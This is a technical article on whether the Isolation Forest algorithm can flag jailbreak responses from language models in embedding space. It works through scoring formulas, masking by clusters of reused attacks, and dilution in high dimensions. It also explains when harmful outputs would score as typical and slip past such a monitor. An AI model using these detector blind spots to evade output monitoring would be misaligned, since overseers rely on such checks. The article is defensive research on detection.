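# Can Isolation Forest detect jailbreak responses in text-embedding space?

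## How Isolation Forest scores a response

Isolation Forest is an algorithm that finds unusual items in a dataset without needing anyone to label them in advance. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced it in 2008 and described it more fully in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2012). Szalai and Horváth still call it a widely used baseline in *RIFT* (2026) and compare their own detector against it.

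A newer use for Isolation Forest would be detecting jailbreaks. Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past that training. If it works, the model produces a jailbreak response, which is a harmful answer it would otherwise have withheld. Failed attacks usually end in a refusal, but many attacks fall somewhere in between. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts the answers into five kinds: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. Only the successful ones give attackers what they asked for, so a detector that flagged every odd answer to an attack would also flag many harmless ones.

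Researchers have already tried using Isolation Forest to separate harmful answers from ordinary ones after software has turned each answer into a long list of numbers. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) cites their detector, NegBLEURT Forest, among earlier work. Judging such attempts requires knowing what the algorithm computes.

### Why do without labels?

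Detectors are usually classifiers trained on labeled attacks, so they can miss the new attacks that attackers keep inventing. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on prompts, not responses, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated February to December 2023. For a detector trained on the first month and never updated, the share of jailbreaks missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

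This argument against labels is weaker than it looks. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own predictions, using human labels from only the first month, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Slow drift is therefore manageable, but their self-training fails on completely new kinds of attack, which are the main reason to want a detector without labels. Szalai and Horváth explain that, in general, a model trained on labelled anomalies tends to learn those particular anomalies rather than where normal behaviour ends.

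Isolation Forest works on numbers, so a language model first converts each response into an embedding, a vector of typically 768 to 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings are supposed to have embeddings that are close together. A single number in the vector, called a coordinate, rarely has a plain meaning such as "rude" or "about chemistry".

Embeddings can hold information about attacks, at least for prompts. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) describes a random forest trained on embeddings of labelled prompts. On the test set closest to real attacks, one version missed about 4% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. On ToxicChat, a broader collection of undesirable prompts, the same version missed 81%. So even a classifier trained with labels may do well on one collection and poorly on another.

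### Building the trees

Suppose a company has stored 10,000 chatbot responses, each as a vector of 768 numbers. Isolation Forest processes them as follows.

1. Draw 256 responses at random. This is the subsample.
2. Pick one of the 768 coordinates at random, each with the same chance.
3. Find the smallest and largest values of that coordinate in the group, and pick a threshold at random between them. Responses below the threshold go left and the rest go right.
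4. Do the same within each of the two new groups, and keep going. Stop when a group holds a single response (or only identical ones), or when the tree is 8 cuts deep.
5. Build about 100 trees in this way, each from its own subsample.

Every cut compares one coordinate with one threshold. This is called an axis-parallel split because on a two-dimensional plot it would be a horizontal or vertical line. A random forest also consists of trees of such cuts, but it uses labels to choose the coordinate and threshold that best separate the classes (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024, *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*). Isolation Forest has no labels, so it chooses both at random.

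The depth limit of 8 comes from the size of the subsample. A tree that halved its groups exactly at every cut would need log₂ 256 = 8 levels of cuts to put each of 256 points in its own group. Random cuts are much less even, so some leaves (the end points of the tree) still hold several responses when the tree stops growing. This does little harm because the method does not have to separate every normal point from its neighbours, as Hîji points out in the lecture notes *Anomaly Detection*. The settings of 256 points, 8 levels and 100 trees are also the defaults in scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, a standard Python implementation. They limit the computation, since 100 trees use at most 25,600 responses between them, even if the company has stored millions.

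To score a response, the software sends it down each tree and counts the cuts it passes before it reaches a leaf. That count is the path length, h(x). If the leaf holds several points, the software adds an estimate of how many more cuts would have separated them, so a path length can exceed 8. The software can score a response that wasn't in the subsample. *Hybrid Isolation Forest* (Marteau, Soheily-Khah and Béchet, 2017) reproduces the original pseudocode with the correction for leaves that hold several points.

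Unusual points get short paths because each threshold is equally likely to land anywhere between the smallest and largest values, so a cut is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one. Suppose 255 responses have values spread from 0 to 1 on some coordinate and one response has the value 5. A cut on that coordinate has a 4 in 5 chance of landing in the gap and isolating the odd response at once. A response in the middle of the others takes more cuts to isolate because each cut removes only some of its neighbours. In an illustration from the 2008 paper, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reprints, a normal point takes twelve cuts to isolate and an anomaly takes four.

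### From path length to score

A raw path length is hard to interpret, since paths get longer as the subsample grows. Liu, Ting and Zhou therefore divide by a typical path length and turn the result into a number between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

Here E[h(x)] is the average path length of the response x over all the trees, n is the size of the subsample, and c(n) is the typical path length in a tree built from n points:

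c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

H(m) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. The formula comes from computer science, where it gives the average number of steps in an unsuccessful search of a random binary search tree, which has the same shape as an isolation tree. For example, with three points, the first cut isolates one point and the second separates the other two, so the path lengths are 1, 2 and 2, and their average is 5/3. The formula gives the same result, 2 × 1.5 − 4/3 = 5/3.

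For 256 points, H(255) is about 6.12, and so c(256) = 12.24 − 1.99, or about 10.2. The scores follow:

| Average path length | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.58 |
| 10.2 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.44 |

A response with an average path of 4 stands out clearly, while one with an average path of 10.2 is about as easy to isolate as a typical point. In theory scores run from 0 to 1, but the depth limit narrows the range, so differences of a few hundredths can matter. With 256 distinct points, the shortest possible path is a single cut, which gives a score of 0.93. The longest path, in which each of eight cuts removes just one point and leaves 248 together, gives about 0.29.

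### "Few and different"

Liu, Ting and Zhou describe anomalies as "few and different", and Isolation Forest relies on both properties. Whether harmful responses are few depends on the traffic. They may be rare among a chatbot's everyday answers, but in a test that sends only jailbreak prompts to a poorly defended model, they could well be the majority, and the refusals would then be the anomalies.

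When anomalies are numerous enough to form a cluster, they make one another harder to detect, an effect known as masking. Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 responses are near-copies produced by the same popular jailbreak. A subsample of 256 will contain about five of them. Even if four cuts separate this group from the other responses, the tree still has to separate its members, which adds about 2.6 cuts on average. The path grows from 4 to 6.6, and the score drops from 0.76 to 0.64. With only 20 copies in the collection, most subsamples would contain one or none, and masking would largely disappear.

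Liu and colleagues use small subsamples to counter masking, and they report that the method is robust against it. However, Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that as the sample grows, the method fails to detect dense clusters of anomalies. This is a problem for detecting jailbreaks, because attacks that work get shared and reused, which can produce such clusters.

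Swamping is the opposite error, in which the detector flags normal items because they lie close to anomalies or at the edge of the data. A harmless answer about drug doses could get a short path if it lies near harmful ones, and so could a harmless answer in a rarely used language if it lies far from all other answers.

The score only ranks responses, so flagging them also requires a threshold. Users usually set it through the contamination rate, which is the share of items they want flagged. At a rate of 1%, the software flags 100 of the 10,000 responses, whatever they contain. It therefore misses at least 200 harmful responses if there are 300, and raises at least 80 false alarms if there are only 20. Scikit-learn's default automatic setting avoids the need to choose a rate by putting the threshold at a score of 0.5, but that score marks the typical path length, not a boundary between harmful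 and harmless responses.

### What the forest is fitted on

In the unlabelled setting, the detector learns from a mix of normal and harmful items, with no labels to tell them apart. In the one-class setting, it learns only from items known to be normal and then scores new ones. MathWorks' *Anomaly Detection with Isolation Forest* treats these as separate tasks, which it calls outlier detection and novelty detection. The one-class setting still needs some labelling, because someone must confirm that the training data is normal. This check need not be perfect, since Pelletier found that a small proportion of anomalies in the training data does little damage.

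Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam, in *Anomaly Detection Forest*, dispute Liu and colleagues' report that Isolation Forest works well without anomalies in the training sample. They point out that the trees place thresholds only between values seen in training. Suppose the harmless training responses range from 0 to 1 on some coordinate, with one rare response at 1. A harmful response at 5 will follow the same branch as the response at 1 at every cut on that coordinate. If the two are otherwise alike, they end in the same leaf with the same path length, so the extra distance does not affect the score.

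Sternby and colleagues built a variant that also places cuts outside the observed range, and it beat Isolation Forest on 14 public data sets in the one-class setting. They designed it for that setting, so the result is not very surprising, but results from the two settings should still not be pooled.

### Measuring success

Suppose a detector gives two harmful responses scores of 0.70 and 0.48, and five harmless responses scores of 0.60, 0.50, 0.46, 0.45 and 0.42. At a threshold of 0.55, it flags one of the two harmful responses, a true positive rate of 50%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.47 flags both harmful responses but doubles the false positive rate to 40%.

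Because these rates change with the threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on one. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal item. The two harmful and five harmless responses in the example form ten pairs. The harmful response at 0.70 scores above all five harmless ones and the one at 0.48 scores above three, so the AUROC is 8/10, or 0.8. Chance would give 0.5, and a lower value means the ranking is worse than chance.

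A detector with a decent AUROC can still be useless. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a false positive rate of 20% produces about 200 false alarms for every harmful response.

### Two ways to fail

The cuts may miss a difference that the embedding contains. Under the default settings, a response passes through at most 8 cuts in each of 100 trees, or 800 in all. That is about one cut per coordinate if the embedding has 768 coordinates, but if it has 4,096, the cuts can use fewer than a fifth of them. If harmfulness shows up in only a handful of coordinates, almost none of the cuts will use those coordinates, although Liu and colleagues reported good results with many irrelevant attributes.

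More cuts would not always help, because the difference may lie in a combination of coordinates. Marteau and colleagues show this in two dimensions by fitting an Isolation Forest to 1,000 normal points drawn from a ring around an empty centre. Anomalies near the ring's outer edge were easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.925. For anomalies in the empty centre the AUROC was 0.441, slightly worse than chance. Those points were far from every normal point, but their values on each coordinate alone looked ordinary. Distance from the centre would separate them on its own, and Marteau and colleagues note that switching to coordinates that include it removes the problem. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* similarly concludes, from a formula for the expected path length, that anomalies in the middle of the data may be harder to detect than those at the boundary.

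The other possibility is that the features contain no difference between a jailbreak response and a safe one. A jailbreak response is typical-looking if its measured features fall where those of ordinary safe responses fall. This could happen if dangerous instructions were written in the calm, numbered style of a recipe and the embedding mainly reflected style and general subject. Isolation Forest scores only the vector, so two responses with the same vector get the same score, however different their consequences. Better cuts or a change of coordinates might help a detector that misses a real difference in the features, but distinguishing a jailbreak response from a harmless one with the same vector requires measuring something else.

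## Exact results on path length in one dimension

If each response has only one measured feature, such as its length in words, its expected path length can be calculated from a formula without building trees. Qin-Cheng Zheng and colleagues derive this formula in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* and use it to calculate how far an anomaly must lie from the normal values before Isolation Forest ranks it first.

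Zheng and colleagues call their formula the first of its kind, although Pelletier had already derived an analytical expression for the score of an infinitely large forest. Before both, *A Mathematical Assessment of the Isolation Tree Method for Anomaly Detection* (Morales, Ramírez and Ramos, 2020) proved that the average path length converges to its expected value as the number of trees grows.

### Tree growth as a random walk

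Sort the values from smallest to largest, x₁ to xₙ, and follow one of them, xᵢ, down a tree. The group that contains xᵢ is always an unbroken run of values, so its smallest and largest members describe it completely. A cut to the left of xᵢ raises the smallest member, and a cut to the right lowers the largest. The chance that a cut lands in a particular gap is the width of that gap divided by the width of the whole group. The two ends therefore perform a random walk, in which each step depends only on where they are now. The walk stops when both ends have reached xᵢ, and the number of steps is the path length. Its expected value is:

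E[h(xᵢ)] = Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The first sum runs over the gaps to the left of xᵢ (j from 2 to i) and the second over the gaps to its right (j from i+1 to n). We can compute them separately because a cut on the right leaves the relative widths of the gaps on the left unchanged. A cut on the right makes the next cut more likely to fall on the left, but if it does fall there, each left-hand gap's chance of containing it is the same as before.

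Each fraction is the probability that a cut in that gap lengthens the path of xᵢ. For example, with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, a cut between 0 and 1 lengthens the path of 10 only if it comes before any cut between 1 and 10, since any of those would already have separated 10 from both 0 and 1. The first cut is equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 10, so the probability is 1/10. Szalai and Horváth interpret the fraction as the apparent size of the gap seen from xᵢ, so a distant gap looks smaller than a nearby one of the same width. The nearest gap on each side contributes 1, however wide it is.

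The formula assumes infinitely many trees. Zheng and colleagues also bound the error of a finite forest, but their bound is too loose to be useful at the default settings of 256 points and 100 trees. There, the upper bound on the probability of being wrong by one cut or more is 1.99, and a probability can never exceed 1. In their experiments, though, the error fell quickly as they went from 100 trees to 1,000 on single features from simulated data, flower measurements and network traffic.

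### A worked example

For the value 10, the sum is 7/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10, or about 1.34. The same calculation for all five values gives:

| Value | Cuts on the left | Cuts on the right | Expected path length | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.28 | 3.28 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.88 | 3.38 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0 | 1.34 | 0.70 |

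As hoped, 10 ranks first, but the harmless value 0 ranks second, ahead of 3, which is next to the large gap. A single cut can isolate 0 because it has neighbours on only one side, while isolating 3 takes a cut on each side.

This difference between the edges and the middle grows with the number of values. For 256 evenly spaced values with no anomaly, the two end values have an expected path of 6.1 and a score of 0.66 in fully grown trees, while the middle ones have a path of about 10.9 and a score of 0.48. If the feature were response length, the shortest and longest responses in an ordinary collection would look suspicious.

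Moving the outlier from 10 to 1,000 would shorten its path only from 1.34 to 1.00, the lowest possible value.

### How wide the gap must be

Zheng and colleagues compare Isolation Forest with k-nearest-neighbour detection (k-NN), which scores a value by its average distance to its k nearest values. For both methods, they count an anomaly as detected only if it ranks as more anomalous than every normal value.

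The thresholds depend on how unevenly the normal values are spread. Let U be the widest gap between adjacent normal values and L the narrowest. The density ratio κ = U/L is 1 when the spacing is even. For a cluster of anomalies, U and L also cover the gaps inside the cluster. With n₀ normal values and n₁ anomalies, the required gaps are as follows, where the results for the central value and the cluster give only the order of growth, in units of the normal spacing.

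| Anomaly | Isolation Forest | k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| One value at the edge | Uκ | U + (k−1)(U−L)/2 |
| One value in a central gap | order √(n₀κ), on each side | order k(U−L), on each side |
| A cluster at the edge | order n₁²κ | order k(U−L) |

Some concrete numbers help here. Suppose there are 1,000 normal values, each one unit from the next. Putting them into the path-length formula, and using k = 20 for k-NN, gives these minimum gaps:

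| Anomaly | Isolation Forest | k-NN, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One value at the edge | just over 1 | just over 1 |
| One value in a central gap | about 33 on each side | just over 6 on each side |
| A cluster of 11 at the edge | about 137 | just over 11 |

(Even spacing makes U−L zero, so the k-NN orders in the first table would vanish. The proofs contain bounds that grow with k itself.)

**One value at the edge.** This case resembles a single odd response, such as one far longer than all the others. If the gap next to that value is wider than Uκ, the value is guaranteed to rank first. A narrower gap may or may not be enough. For example, among the values 0, 1.01, 1.51, 2.51 and 3.51, the widest gap is next to 0, but 3.51 has a shorter expected path (1.99 against 2.01).

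The guarantee is very conservative on realistic data. Zheng and colleagues assume that κ is at least √(n+3), about 16 for 256 values, and found this true of nearly all the 930,751 features without repeated values that they checked in OpenML, a public collection of datasets. The evenly spaced examples don't satisfy this assumption, but the path-length formula still applies to them. For 256 values drawn uniformly at random, κ usually exceeds 1,000, so the guarantee would require a gap wider than the range of the normal values. Isolation Forest does much better in practice. In the researchers' tests on sets of 20 random values, it picked out anomalies at the edge even when some of them were not far from the rest.

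**One value in a central gap.** Suppose a chatbot's refusals are all short and its full answers all long. A harmful response of medium length would fall between these two clusters of normal responses. Isolation Forest has to cut it off on both sides, but the shortest refusal on only one, so the gap must be much wider for the harmful response to stand out. The required width also grows with the number of normal values, but only as the square root.

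Ranking first is a strict test, however. In the example with 1,000 normal values, a central anomaly with gaps of 20 on each side ranks third, behind the two end values. With gaps of 12 it ranks ninth, so a user who flagged the top 1% (ten values) would still catch it, with nine false alarms.

**A cluster at the edge.** Many outputs from one attack template could form a cluster if the template makes them alike on the measured feature, but they may not, because the same template can carry requests about very different subjects. If they do, masking makes the required gap grow quickly with the cluster's size. In the evenly spaced example, clusters of 3, 5 and 11 need gaps of about 9, 26 and 137, which are close to n₁². The spacing within the cluster hardly matters, since the formula depends only on ratios of distances. Eleven almost identical values would need a gap of about 148, compared with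 137 for the evenly spaced ones.

k-NN manages with a much smaller gap, provided that k is larger than the cluster. With k = 10, the nearest neighbours of each of the 11 anomalies are the other ten, and k-NN misses the cluster however far away it is. Isolation Forest has no such setting to get wrong, which is what Zheng and colleagues mean when they call it more "parameter-adaptive". That is a real advantage for someone who doesn't know how many responses an attack has produced, but the price is a far wider gap.

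Subsampling reduces the required gap, which is roughly n₁² times the spacing between normal values. If each tree sees a quarter of the data, the cluster has a quarter as many members and the normal values lie about four times as far apart, so the required gap falls to about a quarter of its original size.

Szalai and Horváth observed the same effect with their own detector, which matches Isolation Forest exactly in one dimension but uses distances instead of random cuts in higher dimensions. On mammography data with many nearly identical anomalies, its AUROC rose from 0.859 with 256 points per tree to 0.914 with 4. On satellite data, the same change lowered it from 0.677 to 0.611, so smaller subsamples do not help on every dataset.

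### Values the trees have not seen

All these thresholds assume that the anomaly is in the data used to build the trees. For a new value outside the range of that data, Zheng and colleagues prove that the expected path length equals that of the nearest end value. If the new value falls in a gap, its expected path length is a linear interpolation between those of its two neighbours.

This proves, in one dimension, the weakness that Sternby and colleagues pointed out. It also means that in the one-class setting, no new value can score higher than the highest-scoring normal training value.

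The unlabelled setting has the same difficulty in a milder form. If each tree uses 256 of 10,000 responses, any particular response is missing from about 97% of the subsamples, and the trees built on those subsamples score it as a new value. An extreme response still gets a short path, because it shares the path of whichever response lies at the edge of the subsample. But the calculated thresholds don't apply directly to the default settings. Zheng and colleagues also leave out the usual limit of 8 cuts. They say that the limit doesn't change the order of the paths, but they don't prove this.

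### Why the formula stops at one dimension

Zheng and colleagues show that applying the formula to each coordinate and averaging the results fails even for four points in two dimensions: (1,1), (2,3), (3,4) and (4,5). The formula therefore can't be reliably extended this way to embeddings, which have hundreds of coordinates.

For the point (1,1), the first coordinate gives a path of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6 and the second gives 1 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 19/12. The average is 492/288, or about 1.708. In a real tree, which picks a coordinate at random for every cut, the calculation goes as follows:

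- The first cut isolates (1,1) with probability 5/12.
- With probability 7/24 it leaves (1,1) with one other point, and one more cut finishes the job.
- With probability 7/24 it leaves (1,1) with two other points, and separating it takes another 17/12 cuts on average.

The expected path is therefore 1 + 7/24 + (7/24 × 17/12) = 491/288, or about 1.705. The two results differ because a cut on one coordinate removes points from the group, which also changes the gaps on the other coordinate. Splitting the path into a left and a right part fails for the same reason. For the point (3,4), the two parts add up to 744/288, but the true value is 745/288.

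These differences are tiny, so averaging could still be a good approximation even though it is not exact. But the error can be larger, and it can go in either direction. For example, when a point at (0,0) is surrounded by (1,2), (2,−1), (−1,−2) and (−2,1), its expected path length is exactly 3 on each coordinate alone but about 3.16 in trees that use both.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Morales and colleagues gave a formula for the number of possible trees when no points share a coordinate value. By this formula, five points allow 14 different trees in one dimension, 224 in two and almost 5 trillion in 768. They judged the method suitable for finding anomalies in one dimension, but concluded that in two dimensions the meaning of the expected path length depends on how the points are arranged, so no general guarantee of quality is possible.

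None of the three thresholds has been proven beyond one dimension, so none has a proven counterpart for embeddings. This includes the n₁² rule for clusters, the result most relevant to reused attacks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it may still be possible to find upper and lower bounds on the path lengths of normal and anomalous points, but they leave that work to others.

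## Theory and simulation in many dimensions

Without an exact formula for embeddings, we have to rely on rougher calculations and simulated data to judge how Isolation Forest behaves in 768 dimensions. They point to three separate problems:

- **Dilution:** most cuts fall on coordinates that have nothing to do with harmfulness.
- **A spread-out signal:** a large overall difference consists of pieces too small for any single cut to pick up.
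- **Concentration:** nearly all points end up with the same score.

Researchers have proposed many changes to the algorithm, and some of them reduce one of these problems while making another worse.

### Dilution

A response passes through at most 8 cuts in each tree, so at most 8 of its 768 coordinates affect its path. Suppose only one coordinate separates harmful responses from safe ones. Each cut misses it with probability 767/768, so the probability that a path uses it at least once is

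1 − (767/768)^8 ≈ 0.01

If a tenth of the coordinates carry the signal, the probability is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 0.57. It rises quickly with the share of useful coordinates:

| Coordinates that carry the signal | Paths that use at least one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 of 768 | 1% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% |

This 1% barely changes the anomaly score. In the optimistic case where any cut on the useful coordinate isolates the harmful response at once, the coordinate shortens the expected path by about 0.06 from its typical length of 10.2. This raises the score from 0.500 to 0.502, a difference that chance easily hides. Path lengths in random binary search trees with 256 leaves have a standard deviation of about 2.8, so an average over 100 trees still has a random error of almost 0.3. Building 10,000 trees would reduce the error to about 0.03, but the harmless responses would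 still differ from one another on the other 767 coordinates.

If a tenth of the coordinates are useful, the same optimistic assumption gives an average path length of about 6.7 and a score of 0.64, which is high enough to notice.

Isolation Forest does worse still when an anomaly is an unusual combination of common values. *PIDForest* (2019), which proposes a variant of Isolation Forest, gives the example of a white elephant among animals. Elephants and white animals are both common, so isolating a white elephant takes cuts on both type and colour. In an embedding with 768 coordinates, only about one path in 10,500 cuts on both coordinates of a given pair. In a forest of 100 trees, about one harmful response in a hundred would therefore have such a path.

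### The claim about irrelevant attributes

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that Isolation Forest works well even when many attributes are irrelevant. In a survey co-authored by Ting, Cao and colleagues repeat the claim but warn that applying isolation methods directly to unstructured data, such as text, may not be appropriate.

In the original experiment, Liu and colleagues added 506 columns of uniform random noise to mammography and thyroid datasets with six attributes each, bringing each to 512. As an extra step before building each tree, they ranked the attributes by kurtosis and kept only the top ones. Kurtosis is high when a variable has a few extreme values. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one. Detection improved as the number of attributes they kept approached the original six.

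Without the ranking, only about 9% of paths would have used any of the six real attributes, so the filter must account for much of the result. Uniform noise was also easy to filter out because it has unusually low kurtosis. The useless coordinates of an embedding may not be as easy to reject, since some might take extreme values for harmless reasons, such as when a few responses are in Finnish or consist entirely of code. The default algorithm has no such filter.

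*PIDForest* reports a test of the default algorithm, also on mammography and thyroid data, with 50 columns of uniform noise added to the six real ones. The noise reduced Isolation Forest's AUROC from 0.862 to 0.722 on the mammography data and from 0.819 to 0.641 on the thyroid data. About 60% of paths in this test would use at least one real attribute, slightly more than the 57% calculated above for an embedding in which a tenth of the coordinates are useful. AUROC can therefore fall this far even when most paths use a real attribute, probably because most real anomalies need more than one informative cut.

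Isolation Forest did worse in a simulation from the same paper. Each of the 1,000 simulated points had two informative coordinates, drawn from a mixture of two bell-shaped clusters, and up to 19 noise coordinates. The 100 least likely points counted as anomalies, and each detector was judged by how many of them were among its 100 highest-scoring points. With six or more noise coordinates, Isolation Forest did no better than picking points at random. Many of these anomalies were hard to find because they were only slightly less likely than normal points, so the result doesn't mean that six noise coordinates would hide a response that lies far from everything else.

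### A signal spread over many coordinates

Dilution would disappear if every coordinate carried some of the signal, but each cut might then have too little to work with. Suppose the coordinates are independent and harmful responses differ from safe ones by 0.3 standard deviations on every one of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total difference is

0.3 × √768 ≈ 8.3 standard deviations

A detector that added up all the coordinates, each with the correct sign, would separate the two groups almost perfectly. An axis-parallel split uses only one coordinate, where the difference is still 0.3. If the values are normally distributed and harmful responses are shifted upwards, a random harmful response would have a higher value on that coordinate than a random safe one only 58% of the time.

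Finding the right signs, or more generally the right direction, normally takes labels. An unlabelled detector could instead measure each response's distance from the average response, which combines all the coordinates without needing a direction. In this example it would reach an AUROC of about 0.88, which is much better than any single coordinate but well below the nearly perfect result with the correct direction.

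The figure of 8.3 depends heavily on the coordinates being independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1 and all the shifts went the same way, the difference along the best possible direction would be only 0.94 standard deviations. Each coordinate would still shift by 0.3, but the shifts would largely repeat the same information. Embedding coordinates are unlikely to be fully independent, so 8.3 shows how much axis-parallel splits could miss rather than how much they miss in practice.

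### Concentration

In many dimensions, distances between random points become nearly equal. Suppose each point has 768 independent coordinates, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The typical distance from the centre is √768, or about 27.7, and it varies by only about 0.7 from point to point. The points therefore lie in a thin shell around an almost empty centre, and two of them are typically about 39 apart.

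Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, measured what this does to Isolation Forest's scores. The simulation used sets of 1,000 points with independent coordinates and the default settings. For data with a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the scores, divided by their mean, fell as follows:

| Dimensions | Relative spread of scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.078 |
| 100 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 |
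| 10,000 | 0.018 |

Scores can rank points correctly even when they are close together, but in Angiulli's plots for uniformly distributed data, the ranking also deteriorated as the number of dimensions grew. At 10 dimensions, the points farthest from the mean correctly had the highest scores, but at 10,000 the score was almost independent of that distance.

The random error of the trees may explain much of this. The error of almost 0.3 in the average path length would by itself give the scores a relative spread of nearly 0.02, which is about all the spread that remains at 10,000 dimensions. More trees would reduce the error, but the real differences between points also shrink as the number of dimensions grows, so the forest would need more and more trees.

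The simulation has limited implications for jailbreaks because it contained no separate group of anomalies, only ordinary points that happened to lie somewhat farther out than others. Concentration can even make a truly different point easier to find by other means. In the spread-out signal example, harmful responses would lie about 28.9 from the centre instead of 27.7, and this small difference is noticeable only because the safe responses' distances from the centre vary so little.

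The other limitation is the assumption that coordinates are independent. Angiulli points out that when coordinates depend on one another, the relevant dimension is the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables that can describe the data. The encoder's design sets the number of coordinates in an embedding at 768, so that number doesn't measure how many unrelated ways texts vary. If the embeddings had an intrinsic dimension of 20, their scores should behave more like those in the row for 10 dimensions than those in the row for 1,000.

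A low intrinsic dimension would also help with the other two problems. Suppose all 768 coordinates are mixtures of 20 independent factors of equal strength, and harmful responses differ by 8.3 standard deviations along one direction among these factors. A typical coordinate would then show a difference of 8.3/√20, or about 1.9 standard deviations, so nearly every cut would use a coordinate on which harmful responses differ. The total difference might be smaller than 8.3, though, as the example with correlated coordinates shows. The reply that real embeddings have fewer effective dimensions is therefore reasonable and weakens the objection, but it doesn't settle whether harmfulness is among the factors that vary strongly.

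### Word counts and embeddings

Good results on text with thousands of features can be misleading about how well Isolation Forest handles many dimensions, because the features may be word counts. A word-count vector has one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary, and almost all of them are zero for any given response. A word found in one response in a thousand is absent from a random subsample of 256 about 77% of the time. Its coordinate is then constant, so no threshold can split it. Scikit-learn's implementation draws another coordinate when this happens, so the trees choose only among words whose counts vary within the group of responses being split.

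Cuts on rare words are also very effective. If "nitroglycerine" occurs in only one response in the subsample, any cut on that word's coordinate isolates the response at once. The same is true of "bassoon", so a harmless response about orchestral instruments could get an equally short path. Long responses could get short paths too, because they contain more different words.

Embeddings are dense, so nearly every coordinate has a different value for every response. All 768 coordinates therefore remain available and equally likely to be selected at every cut, and a cut on a typical coordinate separates a group of responses rather than a single one. Isolation Forest can therefore find 9,000 word counts easier to handle than 768 embedding coordinates, and results on word counts are weak evidence about embeddings.

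### Coordinates with unequal variance

Isolation Forest has one clear advantage over distance-based methods, which is that the scale of a coordinate doesn't affect it. Multiplying a coordinate by 100 changes neither its chance of being selected for a split nor the groups that the tree forms.

This helps if a few coordinates of an embedding vary far more than the rest. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1. The first coordinate then contributes about 54% of the average squared distance between two responses. A k-NN detector would depend mostly on that coordinate, whatever it represented, while Isolation Forest would use it for one cut in 768.

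*PIDForest* shows how much scale can matter. In the simulation with two clusters, k-NN and several other detectors did well while the noise had about the same scale as the informative coordinates. When the noise ranged from −10 to 10 instead of −2 to 2, their results dropped sharply. (Isolation Forest couldn't profit from its advantage there, because dilution had already ruined its results.)

Distance-based methods can get a similar benefit if every coordinate is first rescaled to the same variance. Treating coordinates equally is a disadvantage when the ones with large variance are the informative ones, because Isolation Forest is no more likely to split on them than on the others.

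### Oblique cuts and rotations

The best-known variant of the algorithm, introduced in *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018), changes the direction of the cuts to address a defect that is visible in two dimensions. Hariri and colleagues placed one cluster of normal points around (0, 10) and another around (10, 0). The standard forest also gave low anomaly scores to the empty areas around (0, 0) and (10, 10), which they call "ghost" clusters. Only the combination of values is unusual there, as in the empty centre of Marteau and colleagues' ring. In an embedding, a jailbreak response could fall into a ghost cluster if each of its coordinates had a familiar value but no safe response combined those values.

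Their forest cuts at an angle. At each step it draws a random direction **n** and a random point **p** within the range of the group, and sends a response **x** to the left if

(**x** − **p**) · **n** ≤ 0

The cut therefore depends on a weighted sum of all the coordinates. The ghosts disappeared, and AUROC on the two clusters rose from 0.869 to 0.999. The gains on real data were smaller. For example, AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.778 on satellite data with 36 attributes, and from 0.859 to 0.862 on mammography data with six.

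If a signal is spread across all coordinates, and the coordinates are independent with equal variance, an oblique cut gains nothing over an axis-parallel one. An oblique cut uses a weighted sum of all coordinates, but the weights are random, and in 768 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, including that of the signal. The part of the 8.3 standard deviations that lies along a random direction is typically 8.3/√768, or 0.3, the same as the shift along a single coordinate.

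When the signal is in a single coordinate, few axis-parallel cuts use it, while oblique cuts all use it but only weakly. If the difference is 8.3 standard deviations on one coordinate out of 768, one axis-parallel cut in 768 uses that coordinate and gets the full 8.3, while every oblique cut gets about 0.3. Donhauzer (2026), in *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities*, describes this geometry and finds that it also limits attempts to give important features more weight. In many dimensions, a moderate increase in a feature's weight barely changes the cuts, and a very large one makes the forest effectively ignore all other features.

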